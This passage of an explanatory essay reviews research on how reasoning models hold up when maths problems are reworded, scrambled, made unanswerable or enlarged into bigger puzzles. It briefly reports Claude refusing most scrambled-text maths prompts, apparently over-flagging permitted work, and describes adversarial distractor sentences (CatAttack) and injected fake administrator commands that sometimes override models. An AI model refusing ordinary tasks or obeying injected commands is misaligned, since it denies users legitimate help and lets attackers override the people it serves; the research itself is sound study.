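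The experimenters then had another model, GPT-5.5, judge whether each clause was truly irrelevant. It passed only 117. One of these was about a discount for buying 50 or more anchors, in a problem where the customer was buying fewer. In one of the rejected clauses, officials reviewed three of a basketball player's baskets and confirmed them as two-pointers instead of three-pointers. A careful reader would change the player's score, so an answer marked wrong on that problem may be right.

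On the 117 remaining questions, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between 0 and 2 points, too little to distinguish from zero. The GPT-4o result is the most informative because the experimenters used the version that was current when the original paper appeared, so improvements in models between 2024 and 2026 cannot explain why its losses disappeared.

This is good evidence that ambiguity caused part of the original drop, but a language model judging a clause that confuses language models may also call it ambiguous, and the filter would then remove the questions that expose the problem. A second judge, Claude Opus 4.6, passed 36% of the clauses, compared with 12% for GPT-5.5, and the two often disagreed, but the drop was close to zero whichever judge did the filtering. The experimenters argue that a reader may reasonably assume that any stated detail matters, since otherwise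 the questioner would have left it out. This is convincing for the basketball clause but less so for the kiwis, because hardly anyone who counts fruit leaves out the small ones.

Scores from people would help settle this, but neither study collected any, so we don't know how often schoolchildren would also subtract the small kiwis.

A later study suggests that irrelevant sentences did distract some models, but that the effect has faded in stronger ones. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) added irrelevant sentences to the same 100 questions in five increasing amounts. A language model again checked that the sentences were irrelevant. Scores were accuracy, weighted towards the questions whose text had changed most. The reasoning model o4-mini scored 98.0% on the original questions and 96.6% with the extra sentences,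 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 94.3% and 94.7%. GPT-4o-mini, an ordinary model, fell from 89.3% to 68.3%, so sentences that passed the relevance check could still distract a model.

### Edits that keep the answer and edits that change the method

Changing the names or layout in a problem is an *answer-preserving perturbation*, because it leaves the mathematics and the answer the same. Such changes test whether a model depends on the wording, but they are poor at detecting memorised answers, since a model that has memorised the answer to a contest problem can still give it when the problem is reworded.

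A *solution-changing perturbation* is a small edit to a problem that makes the original method stop working. For example, each term in the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … is half the one before, and the standard formula for such series gives 2. Changing the denominators to get 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … produces a similar-looking sum, but the formula does not apply and the sum grows without limit. A model that answers 2 has relied on the problem's appearance rather than its content.

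A model may fail an edited problem because the edit made it harder. MATH-Perturb (2025), a set of altered competition problems, includes both simple edits and hard ones that change the required method. Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025), in *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, object that a drop in accuracy on the hard edits mixes the effect of the change with the effect of extra difficulty. The wrong answers can help separate the two effects. A model that applies the old method to the new problem is reciting, whereas one that tries a suitable method but fails to carry it through may only have found the problem too hard.

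### The Putnam problems in disguise

Hao and colleagues instead changed problems and their answers but kept the plan of each solution. They used all 1,051 problems set between 1938 and 2024 in the Putnam competition, a very difficult contest for university students in North America. Most of the older problems came from scanned books, so models were less likely to have seen them in training.

Each problem had four versions with new variable names and one rewritten version. For example, a 1938 problem asks what proportions give a buoy with two conical ends the largest volume for a fixed surface area. In the renamed versions, the radius r became "radius", "monument", "perimeterlength" or the meaningless string "qzxwvtnp". In the rewritten version, the buoy has only one cone. The solver still writes formulas for surface area and volume, eliminates a variable and finds the maximum, but the best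 ratio of height to radius rises from about 0.89 to about 1.55.

To make each rewrite, a language model extracted the plan from the official solution, replaced one of the mathematical objects, carried the change through each step, and wrote a problem to match. Five copies of OpenAI's o3 then checked the rewrite, and all five had to approve it twice in a row. The researchers inspected a tenth of the accepted rewrites by hand and found no substantive errors.

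Renaming lowered the scores of the 18 models only slightly. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of them, solved 78.4% of the original problems and between 72.8% and 75.2% of the renamed ones. On the rewritten problems, it solved 63.5%, while o3 fell from 51.5% to 38.6% and Grok 4 from 60.1% to 45.5%. The median loss across all 18 models was about 10 percentage points.

Much of this loss came from rewrites that were harder than the originals. Hao and colleagues asked another model to compare each original with its rewrite, without telling it which was which. It judged 487 of the rewrites harder, 27 easier and 537 about the same. On the 537 pairs of similar difficulty, average accuracy fell from 21.5% to 18.1%, a loss of 3.4 points. The four kinds of renaming lowered accuracy by between 0.2 and 2.0 points on the same problems. So rewriting still lowered accuracy more than renaming did, but the gap is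 far smaller than in the headline figures.

They also report that, of the problems a typical model solved in the original form, it missed about 40% after a change of names and 70% after a rewrite. But changing the names caused a net loss of only a few points, so the models must also have solved many renamed problems that they had missed before. Since each model answered each version only once, a good part of the 40% must be luck.

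The researchers also gave models the first lines of an expert's solution to a version they had got wrong. This helped significantly with renamed problems but not with rewritten ones. The researchers take this as a sign that the models had lost track of the plan in the rewritten problems, though a short hint would also help less if those problems were harder.

A smaller check on a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, found a larger gap. On the 76 problems for which both versions produced a usable result, its accuracy fell from 56.6% to 32.9% after rewriting. It failed 24 problems that it had solved in their original form, and solved 6 that it had originally failed. Its accuracy also fell by about 12 points when variables were given meaningless names, while the drops from the other three kinds of name were too small to be significant in a sample of this size. The check didn't control for difficulty,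 so we can't tell how much of the drop after rewriting is due to brittleness.

### Problems written backwards, in zigzags and around rectangles

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) scrambles the text of the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems in 13 ways without changing the mathematics.

| What they changed | The transformations |
|---|---|
| Words | Insert "not not" before numbers and adjectives; replace words with their opposites; replace words with arbitrary labels |
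| Separation from a second problem | Alternate the two problems line by line; word by word; character by character |
| Order | Reverse the order of the sentences; the order of the words; the letters within each word |
| Layout | Write the text in a zigzag across several rows; around the edge of a rectangle; back and forth along the rows of a grid; up and down its columns |

In the prompt, the researchers explained each rule in plain English except "not not", which needs no explanation. They told the model to restore the original text before solving the problem. They ran the commercial models 8 times on each problem and the others 16 times.

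GPT-5.4 lost 3% on average across the 13 transformations and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. Two open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) lost far more, although both did well on the ordinary text. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B lost 47% and Nvidia's OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B lost 53%. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, but mostly because it refused to answer.

Claude refused most of the prompts that involved rearranging symbols. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters flagged the scrambled text as an attempt to disguise a forbidden request, but they did not test this. For someone who needs an answer, a refusal is no better than an error, but these refusals don't show whether Claude could have solved the problems.

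All the models coped fairly well with changes to words, but the open-weight ones failed mainly when they had to reassemble the problem from reordered or scattered text. A grid of separate letters breaks up the tokens in which a model normally reads text. On the 2024 problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% when the text ran along the rows of a grid and 65% when it ran up and down the columns. Qwen3-30B scored 16% and about 1% on the same two layouts. The mathematics was identical in both, so the difference must come from decoding the text.

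Golikov and colleagues describe this work as trivial for a person with pen and paper, but they did not test it on people. Copying several hundred characters out of a grid is simple but tedious, and people make copying errors too. The researchers' own short scripts could undo every transformation, so a model that can run code might avoid most of the difficulty. The reported accuracy scores do not separate decoding errors from mathematical errors. Counting how often each model restored the text correctly would have distinguished them.

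The limit on answer length may have added to the drop in accuracy. Each model could write at most about 32,000 tokens, and an answer that reached the limit counted as wrong. Nemotron-7B averaged 27,000 tokens on the rectangle task and solved nothing, so many of its attempts probably hit the limit. The limit is a less likely explanation for Qwen3-30B, which averaged only 13,000 tokens on the column layout and still solved about 1%. Golikov and colleagues found that these models tended to get stuck in long, unproductive loops when they could not parse the text.

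GPT-5.4's result is strong evidence against the change objection in its simplest form, since a model that relied on the usual look of the problems would have scored far lower. But the AIME questions were public well before the test, so the result is not evidence that GPT-5.4 can solve new problems.

### Four problems in one prompt

Golikov and colleagues also ran a test that required no decoding. They gave models several unrelated problems in ordinary text in one prompt, asked for all the answers, and scored only the last one. A person solving four problems on paper might be tired by the fourth, but wouldn't otherwise expect the first three to interfere with it.

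All five open-weight models, which ranged from 7 to 120 billion parameters, became less accurate on the last problem when other problems came before it. The commercial models lost less accuracy, but because of the cost, the researchers tested them only with one problem and with four.

Golikov and colleagues blame the attention mechanism, the part of the network that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. When the models they could inspect were solving the last problem, the middle and late layers gave 10% to 16.5% of their attention to the earlier, irrelevant problems. The researchers propose that future models clear their working notes between steps.

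The measurement shows that the models attended to the old problems, but not that this caused the errors. The errors might also occur because a model puts less effort into each problem when it has several to finish, or because it had little practice with such prompts in training. The whole answer here had a limit of 128,000 tokens, and some attempts reached it. To test whether attention to the old problems causes the errors, an experimenter could remove the earlier solutions from the model's context just before the last problem and see whether its accuracy recovers.

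### Typos and rewordings in olympiad problems

Unlike scrambled grids, typos and clumsy wording are common outside experiments. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) tried such changes on problems from the AI Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for AI systems. The paper announces a competition to predict, from a model's internal workings, whether a model that solves a problem will still solve it after the problem is changed. It lists some examples to show that models can fail after such changes.

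Rewording one geometry problem lowered GPT-5.2's success rate from 100% to 60%. Adding typos to another problem lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate from 60% to 30%. Changing the names in a third lowered Qwen3.5's rate from 60% to 20%, and so did adding an irrelevant detail.

These drops look much worse than the averages that Golikov and colleagues report for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the two sets of figures are hardly comparable, because Štefánik and colleagues picked individual problems as illustrations and give no averages. All their percentages are multiples of ten, which would fit ten attempts at each version. If so, Gemini went from six correct answers to three, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance more than a third of the time even if the typos had no effect. GPT-5.2's drop from ten to six is less likely to be luck, but it would still be unremarkable as the worst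 case among many comparisons. The examples are a good reason to run a larger test, but they don't show how often strong models fail in this way.

Golsefid's study is more systematic, though it used easier problems and older models. Its changes to the problems included rewording, misspellings and different formats, each at up to five levels of severity. o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed within about three points of their normal scores on all of these. Phi4-mini, a small open-weight model, fell from 72.3% to 47.2% when the text contained misspellings and other noise. Size and general ability seem to matter a great deal, as they do for the scrambled AIME problems.

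The newest large models in these experiments are GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each was tested in only one or two of the experiments, and the first three have since had successors. Comparing different models also cannot isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because that requires testing the same model before and after the training.

### Questions that have no answer

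Models failed most consistently on problems edited to have no solution. Štefánik and colleagues altered some olympiad problems this way, for instance by removing a necessary condition. In their two examples, Qwen3.5 and the smaller Qwen3-8B scored 100% on the original and 10% on the unanswerable version.

Golsefid tested the four models on five kinds of unanswerable question based on the grade-school problems, and the results varied widely by kind. When a question lacked necessary information, the models flagged this at least 92% of the time. When it rested on an impossible premise, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini flagged it only 7% or 8% of the time. They usually did the arithmetic and gave a number.

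The prompt may have encouraged this, since it asked for a final numerical answer in a fixed format. But the models received the same instruction with the questions that lacked information, and they did object to those. It seems more likely that they detect a missing number because the calculation requires it, whereas an impossible premise does not prevent the arithmetic. The non-reasoning model GPT-4o-mini did no worse than the reasoning model o4-mini, so training a model to reason does not appear to be the main cause of the problem or to have fixed it.

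This is a real failure to adjust to a small edit, but it differs from the failures of the Amidar and Pong agents. Those agents could no longer do the task, whereas the model can still do the task it practised and does it when it should not.

### Sentences chosen to mislead

None of the experiments so far included a systematic search for the change that would hurt performance most. Researchers needed such a search to find the ring attack on KataGo, a Go program that had looked unbeatable until then.

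CatAttack (2025) applied the same idea to maths problems. The researchers used an automated search to find short, irrelevant sentences that lead a model to a wrong answer. Searching with a leading reasoning model would have been slow and expensive, so they searched with a cheaper model and then tried the successful sentences on stronger ones. Some still worked. One was a remark about how much cats sleep, which gave the paper its name. Because the sentences weren't tied to a particular problem, an attacker could add the same one to many problems. The added sentences made wrong answers several times as frequent and tended to make the models' answers longer.

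The defence used for the basketball clause doesn't apply to CatAttack, because no careful reader would think that the habits of cats affect a sum. In that respect, CatAttack is clearer evidence of brittleness than the irrelevant clauses in GSM-Symbolic. But the effect was much weaker than in Go. KataGo lost nearly every game to its attacker, while the reasoning models made few errors without the added text and still solved most of the problems with it.

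An attacker can also add instructions that conflict with the problem. Golsefid tested these at several strengths, from mild suggestions to use the wrong operation to fake commands from an administrator. o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash withstood all but the strongest level, where their accuracy fell below 80% of its normal value. A model may follow such a command even though it can solve the problem, so this is a weakness in security more than in reasoning.

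Štefánik and colleagues had mathematicians edit problems in misleading ways that exploit conventions or unstated assumptions but keep the answer the same. On one problem, these edits reduced the success rate of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, from 70% to 20%. This is again a single chosen example, but it suggests that someone who understands a problem can find more effective attacks than random typos. GPT-5.4's average loss of 3% on scrambled text does not rule out such weaknesses, because Golikov and colleagues fixed their 13 transformations in advance rather than adapting them to the model.

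## Do reasoning models fail when a puzzle gets larger?

In 2024 and 2025, researchers who enlarged simple puzzles soon reached sizes at which the reasoning models of the time failed. By 2026 the best models could solve much larger puzzles, but in most tests they still failed at some size. How strongly this supports the size objection depends on what the models were trained on, which only their developers know.

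### Four puzzles and how they grow

The best-known experiment came from Apple in June 2025. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), some of whom had also worked on GSM-Symbolic, tested models on four puzzles whose size they could set. They used puzzles instead of contest maths because some of the 2024 AIME problems may have been in the training data. Models did worse on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one, although people did better.

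The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and N disks of different sizes, which start in a pile on the first peg with the largest at the bottom. The solver moves one disk at a time, may never put a larger disk on a smaller one, and has to rebuild the pile on the third peg. To free the largest disk, the solver must first move the other N − 1 disks to the middle peg, and must later move them all again to put them on top of it. If M(N) is the smallest number of moves for N disks, then

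M(N) = 2 · M(N − 1) + 1

which works out to 2^N − 1. Each extra disk roughly doubles the work.

In Checker Jumping, N red checkers and N blue ones face each other in a row with one empty space between them. The colours have to change places. A checker can slide forward into the empty space or jump over one checker of the other colour to reach it, but it can't move backward. Every red checker has to pass every blue one, which takes N² jumps, and the remaining distance takes 2N slides.

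In River Crossing, N actors and their N agents must cross a river by boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The boat holds two people when there are two or three pairs, and three people when there are more.

The Apple version of Blocks World starts with N lettered blocks in two stacks and leaves room for a third. The solver may move only the top block of a stack and must build a single stack that alternates between blocks from the original two.

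| Puzzle | Fewest moves | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 2^N − 1 | 5 disks: 31; 8 disks: 255; 10 disks: 1,023 |
| Checker Jumping | (N + 1)² − 1 | 3 of each colour: 15; 4 of each colour: 24 |
| River Crossing | Roughly in proportion to N | 2 pairs: 5; 3 pairs: 11 |
| Blocks World | Roughly in proportion to N | |

The main comparison paired Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking mode on against the same model with it off, and DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model with the same base. For the version presented at the NeurIPS conference, Shojaee and colleagues added a third pair, QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini, but only for accuracy and the length of its thinking, because OpenAI hides the thinking itself.

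Each model made 25 attempts at each size, without tools. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. A simulator checked the moves. A single illegal move failed the attempt, but a solution didn't have to be the shortest possible. A model that solves a puzzle one time in ten would still fail all 25 attempts about 7% of the time, so a score of zero doesn't quite show that a model can't solve it.

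### What happened as the puzzles grew

On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models were clearly ahead on medium-sized puzzles, and both kinds scored zero on the largest. The pattern was the same when the team gave both models in a pair the same total number of tokens, which let the ordinary model make more attempts.

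This fall to near zero past a certain size is called *complexity collapse*. DeepSeek-R1 solved the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi in 18.2% of attempts and collapsed at nine disks. Reasoning models collapsed at larger sizes than their non-reasoning counterparts, so training them to reason delayed the failure rather than causing it.

The models' chains of thought grew with the puzzle at first, then became shorter near the size at which accuracy collapsed, although most were still far below the token limit. The effect was strongest in o3-mini and weaker in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Shojaee and colleagues saw this as a limit on how well reasoning effort can scale with difficulty. But the number of tokens isn't enough to tell why a model stopped. A model that stops because the list of moves is long would produce the same curve as one that can't reason any further.

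The team also extracted every solution that Claude 3.7 Sonnet considered in its chain of thought. On easy puzzles, the model often found the right solution early and then explored wrong ones. On moderately hard puzzles, it tried wrong solutions first and found the right one late. Past the point of collapse, it found no correct solution and often settled on an early wrong one.

### Giving the models a method

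Shojaee and colleagues added a written procedure to the prompts for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, which should have helped if the models had failed because they couldn't work out a method. The models still collapsed at about the same puzzle sizes. The team concluded that the models have trouble carrying out a procedure as well as finding one.

The Hanoi result supports this conclusion. The prompt included the standard recursive procedure, so the models didn't have to discover a method. They probably knew the procedure already, so it isn't surprising that including it didn't improve their results. But in that case, they can't have failed because they didn't know the method.

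The Checker Jumping result is much weaker evidence. The procedure in that prompt was to try each possible slide and jump and backtrack from dead ends, so the model still had to search for the right moves. Giving it a rule for choosing each move would have been a better test.

### Eleven moves and a hundred moves

The number of moves does not explain the failures by itself. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, almost every time. With ten disks, it could make about 100 correct moves before its first mistake. Yet it failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves, and could make a mistake as early as the fourth move.

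Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the web contains few examples of River Crossing with three or more pairs, so few were in the models' training data. This is plausible, but River Crossing also requires different work from the Tower of Hanoi. Someone who knows the Hanoi procedure never has to choose between moves, while a River Crossing solver has to pick a group for each trip and check who is left on both banks. Shojaee and colleagues also point out that there are far fewer possible ways to make 11 crossings than to make 255 Hanoi moves. But that difference matters only to a solver who has to search, and someone who knows the Hanoi procedure doesn't have to.

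Oddly, Claude also sometimes failed earlier on a bigger puzzle. It made its first error before move 50 with twelve disks, but after move 100 with ten. The team think Claude applied a learned method inconsistently, though random errors could produce the same pattern.

### What the Apple team concluded and conceded

Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models do not develop general problem-solving ability past a certain complexity and that current methods may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

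They also concede two points that limit this conclusion. Their puzzles cover only a narrow part of reasoning. And nobody can say which puzzle is harder for a model without knowing the model's training data, so they use size mainly to follow a model within one puzzle, not to compare puzzles.

The experiment shows that these models failed on large puzzles when they had to solve them without tools, though critics blamed part of the collapse on the test, and the team later dropped some of the largest sizes. It can't show that the limit is fundamental, because all the models came from one short period and later models might overcome it. The team also reported no human scores, and people would surely make mistakes too if they had to write out 255 moves without touching the disks.

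### The earlier results for o1

Researchers at Arizona State University had found a similar decline within a week of o1-preview's release. They used *PlanBench* (2022), their own set of planning problems. Its main test has 600 Blocks World problems with three to five blocks, which take between 2 and 16 steps. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reports that o1-preview solved 97.8% of them, while the best ordinary model, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6%.

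They then tried 110 larger problems, with 6 to 20 blocks and shortest solutions of 20 to 40 steps. The success rate of o1-preview dropped to 23.6%, and most of the problems it solved needed fewer than 28 steps. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, had solved all 600 of the smaller problems in about a quarter of a second each.

Valmeekam and colleagues also disguised the original 600 problems without changing their structure. In Mystery Blocksworld, misleading words replace the usual names for the actions and relations, and o1-preview solved 52.8%. When random strings replaced the names, it solved 37.3%. Both results were far better than GPT-4's 4.3% and 2% on such problems, but a solver that used only the stated rules would have done as well on the disguised problems as on the originals.

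As with the unanswerable maths questions, o1-preview was poor at noticing that a task was impossible. Given 100 Blocks World problems with no solution, it identified 27 as impossible and wrote a full plan for 54.

The number of reasoning tokens levelled off as the problems became harder, and the researchers suspected that OpenAI had limited it in this early version of the model. If so, the limit caused some of the decline on larger problems. The same could be true of any closed model whose reasoning stops getting longer as problems get harder.

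### Nine puzzles and newer models

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, April 2026) extended the Apple approach to nine puzzles. It kept the Tower of Hanoi, Checker Jumping and River Crossing and added six others, including Sudoku and Rubik's Cube. Six models tried each puzzle at up to six levels of difficulty. Average success was high at the first level and fell most steeply between the third and the fourth.

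The models differed greatly, and none led on every puzzle. GPT-5 Pro succeeded about 80% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro more than 70%, while Kimi K2 Thinking failed to produce a complete, readable answer in nearly half of its attempts. GPT-5 Pro solved logic problems up to level six but failed the Tower of Hanoi at level four, where Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 still succeeded. Only DeepSeek V3.2 solved Rubik's Cube at level six. No model solved a Sudoku above level one.

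Utsho and colleagues conclude that the models use brittle shortcuts. They argue that a model with a real method should get worse gradually, while one that matches patterns should fail abruptly. This is doubtful, because a solver with a perfect method and a small chance of error at each move can also fail abruptly when the number of moves rises sharply. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) reports that this explanation fits results for the Tower of Hanoi.

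Another problem is that the researchers define level five as "beyond typical LRM capacity" (LRM means large reasoning model), so a fall in performance by that level is partly built into the test. They also do not report how many attempts each model made per level. The study is therefore useful for comparing models, but it is weak evidence of where their limits lie.

### Blocks World with thousands of blocks

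Google DeepMind reported a much more favorable result the same month. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3 Pro very large Blocks World problems, along with the formal rules and one solved example. The model had to dig target blocks out of their towers and stack them in a given order. The prompt listed, in scrambled order, which block was on which, so the model first had to work out how the blocks were stacked.

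A plan counts picking up a block and putting it down as two steps. In most of these problems no two targets share a tower, and the length of the shortest plan is then

2 · (number of blocks on top of targets) + 2 · (number of targets − 1)

The easiest problem in one series has two targets, one under seven blocks and the other under three. Its shortest plan therefore takes 2 · 10 + 2 · 1 = 22 steps.

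The team also rewrote most of the problems as abstract graphs. Blocks became nodes, which the model had to detach and reattach under rules with no reference to towers or a tabletop. The table below gives the number of problems solved in each version.

| What grows | Blocks solved | Graphs solved | Shortest plan for the hardest blocks problem solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of towers, their height and the number of targets | 16 of 33 | 14 of 33 | 536 steps |
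| Number of towers, with one target in each | 14 of 43 | 13 of 43 | 766 steps |
| Height of 12 towers, with one target in all | 13 of 48 | 14 of 48 | 619 steps |
| Number of towers, with two targets in each | 18 of 50 | Not tested | 860 steps |

(The main text of the paper gives a success rate of about 58% for the second and fourth rows, which doesn't match these counts from its appendix.)

The success rates look low because the series continue far past the sizes the model could handle, so the point where failures begin is more informative. In the first row, Gemini 3 Pro solved the 15 smallest blocks problems with the shortest possible plans, the longest of which took 422 steps. It failed the next one, solved the one after that, and failed the remaining 16. On the last problem in the second row, it gave a 16-step plan when the shortest solution took 1,614 steps. Gemini 3 Pro therefore also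 collapses, but at a size far beyond anything o1-preview could solve.

The graph version did not show such a clear limit. Gemini 3 Pro failed the easiest graph problem, which takes 22 steps, and solved the hardest in the same series, which takes 1,284. The paper's abstract compares the model favorably with conventional planning programs, but those programs had only 60 seconds per problem. They were also general planners, and a short program written for these problems would solve them easily.

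Other results for newer models are similar. In *SafeGen-LLM* (2026), GPT-5.2 solved all 48 Blocks World problems in a series of increasing complexity. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), disguising planning problems reduced the number solved by 41% for DeepSeek-R1, 26% for GPT-5 and 13% for Gemini 3 Pro. On the small PlanBench problems, replacing the usual words with misleading ones had reduced the number o1-preview solved by 46%. The problem sets differ, but newer models seem to depend much less on familiar names.

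The strongest models of late 2026 have done better still on sliding puzzles. *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles* (2026) reports a test of models working without tools or feedback on boards with varying numbers of blocks. OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 5.5 scored 100% on both accuracy measures, execution and coordination. However, their plans were on average 8 to 13 moves too long, although the prompt asked for the shortest plan. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and older model, scored 97% for execution but only 58% for coordination.

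### Why the results conflict

The results conflict most sharply on Blocks World. In the Apple study, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in only 44% of its attempts at puzzles with four blocks. Gemini 3 Pro later solved puzzles with thousands of blocks.

Newer models are part of the explanation. The nine-puzzle study included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Apple had also tested. Claude again broke down early on River Crossing, while Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro remained reliable to much higher levels. All the models received the same puzzles, so an easier test can't explain the difference.

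But the larger Blocks World problems, in the DeepMind version, are also simpler in one way. The table has unlimited room, so the solver can put every unwanted block on it and then ignore it. The Apple version has room for only three stacks, so the solver has to plan for the fact that a block it moves out of the way may land on top of another that it needs soon. A problem with thousands of blocks can therefore need less planning than one with ten blocks and little space, even though its solution is longer.

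Bohnet and colleagues found some evidence of this. With two targets in each tower, the model can save steps by moving some blocks straight to the new stack instead of putting them on the table first. Gemini 3 Pro still solved about a third of these problems, but most of its plans were 25% to 35% longer than necessary, so it seems to have fallen back on a simpler method. Testing Gemini 3 Pro on the three-stack version, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the version with a table, would show how much of the conflict comes from the models and how much from the puzzles.

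The studies also disagree about whether models think less as puzzles get harder. The models Apple tested used fewer thinking tokens as puzzles approached the size at which their accuracy collapsed, whereas Gemini 3 Pro used about 47 tokens for each step of the shortest plan, however long the plan was. Its failed attempts tended to be among those with the most thinking. This is evidence against the idea that all reasoning models think less on hard problems, although the 47-token figure comes only from successful plans.

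### Larger than what?

An experimenter can make sure that a game-playing agent's test mazes are larger than any it saw in training. The puzzle studies also vary size, but the experimenters did not choose the models' training data and mostly do not know what was in it.

This makes it hard to say when a puzzle is larger than those in training. A textbook may print the full solution for three or four disks and then explain the procedure for any number. A model trained on that textbook has been shown the method for ten disks but not the moves. Developers can also generate practice problems of any size automatically, and some models may have trained on Blocks World problems larger than those in PlanBench. If a model fails at nine disks, we can't tell whether it failed to extend what it had learned or had learned very little about the puzzle. Success is just as ambiguous, because the model may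 have practised at that size.

*Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) avoids this problem by training small models on the Apple puzzles at known sizes. In Blocks World, one model solved 84% of puzzles with eight or nine blocks and 75% with ten, all larger than the puzzles it was trained on. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, solved 21% to 25% of the validation puzzles and none of the larger ones. Whether a skill carries over to larger puzzles therefore depends partly on the network. On the Tower of Hanoi, the best model solved only the single-disk version. These models are tiny by current standards, so the results don't carry over to reasoning models, but this is the kind of experiment needed to address the size objection.

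For large models, the best substitute is a problem so big and so oddly presented that nobody is likely to have written one like it before. The hardest graph problem that Gemini 3 Pro solved, which had 98 branches of more than 50 nodes each, is a good candidate. Unless Google trained it on similar graphs, the model must have applied a general method at a size it had never seen. That is evidence against the strong form of the size objection, that a system can only handle the sizes it was trained on. But Gemini also failed the smallest graph problem, so having a general method does not make a model reliable.

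A fair test must also account for the extra moves a larger puzzle requires. Going from seven disks to eight raises the number of moves from 127 to 255, and a plot of accuracy against the number of disks doesn't adjust for this. A developer could test the size objection directly by training one model without puzzles above a certain size and comparing it with a model trained on them.

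## How much of the puzzle failure was caused by the test?

The test caused some of the failures but not the main result. The Apple team included River Crossing puzzles that have no solution and Tower of Hanoi puzzles whose solutions were too long for the models' length limit, and later removed both. The models also failed on smaller puzzles without these faults. Critics still disagree about what those failures show, mainly because Apple did not let the models run code.

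The best-known reply to Apple's study is *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), which appeared within days. Anthropic's Claude Opus did most of the writing. The news site The Decoder later reported that Lawsen had meant it as a joke and that it contained many mistakes. Gary Marcus, who had welcomed the Apple study, made the same point in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*. Some of the reply's criticisms still need an answer, because anyone can check them with simple arithmetic or a known theorem.

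### Room for the answer

Lawsen's first charge was that the models ran out of space. One move in the Tower of Hanoi takes about ten tokens to write, so the full list for N disks takes about

10 · (2^N − 1)

tokens. For 12 disks this is 40,950 tokens, which fits within the limit of 64,000. For 13 disks it is 81,910, which does not. Apple had tested towers of up to 20 disks, so the models were certain to fail on the tallest ones. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped all sizes above 12.

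But the models had already collapsed at eight or nine disks. The solution for eight disks takes about 2,550 tokens, or 4% of the token limit. Shojaee and colleagues add that the first wrong move in the eight-disk puzzle typically came around move 40 of 255, long before the models could have run out of tokens.

Lawsen first avoided this problem by assuming that a model writes out the whole list again after every move, which would use up the limit at six or seven disks. After readers pointed out that the models did not do this, Lawsen dropped the assumption in the revised version and admitted that the collapse comes well before the limit. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, also calculate that space runs out at 13 disks, but they wrongly say that this matches the point where Apple's models failed.

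A small replication, *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (Su, Marques and colleagues, 2025), supports a similar conclusion. It tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek models by asking for complete solutions with up to eight disks. Success fell to near zero as disks were added, even though none of the answers reached the limit of 30,000 tokens.

Lawsen also asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to write a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Nearly all the programs were correct, though there were few trials. This is good evidence that the models know the procedure, or at least the textbook program for it, but it doesn't show that they can carry out the procedure themselves, which is what Apple was testing.

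### Faulty puzzles

In River Crossing, a boat that holds three people can get at most five pairs across. Apple also used this boat in puzzles with six or more pairs, which are impossible to solve, and gave the models a zero for failing them. Lawsen and the AI researcher Lawrence Chan (2025), in *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning*, both pointed this out.

Shojaee and colleagues now use only puzzles with fewer than six pairs because, they explain, larger groups need a boat for four, which changes the nature of the puzzle. They note that the models had mostly failed from three pairs onwards, although the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 moves to solve. The error therefore made the range of failure look wider than it was, but did not cause the failure.

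Lawsen argued that the models had lost marks for correctly recognising that a puzzle was impossible. However, Khan and colleagues found that OpenAI's o4-mini, working without tools, sometimes called solvable River Crossing puzzles "logically impossible". Such a model deserves little credit for giving the same answer to an unsolvable puzzle.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the test with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and used only solvable puzzles. With N pairs and a boat for k people, a solution exists if

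k ≥ 4 or N ≤ 2k − 1

Gemini made ten attempts at each puzzle. It reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes about 200 crossings. It also had little trouble with a boat for two, the size Apple used for two and three pairs. It did worst on puzzles with four or five pairs and a boat for three, especially those with five pairs.

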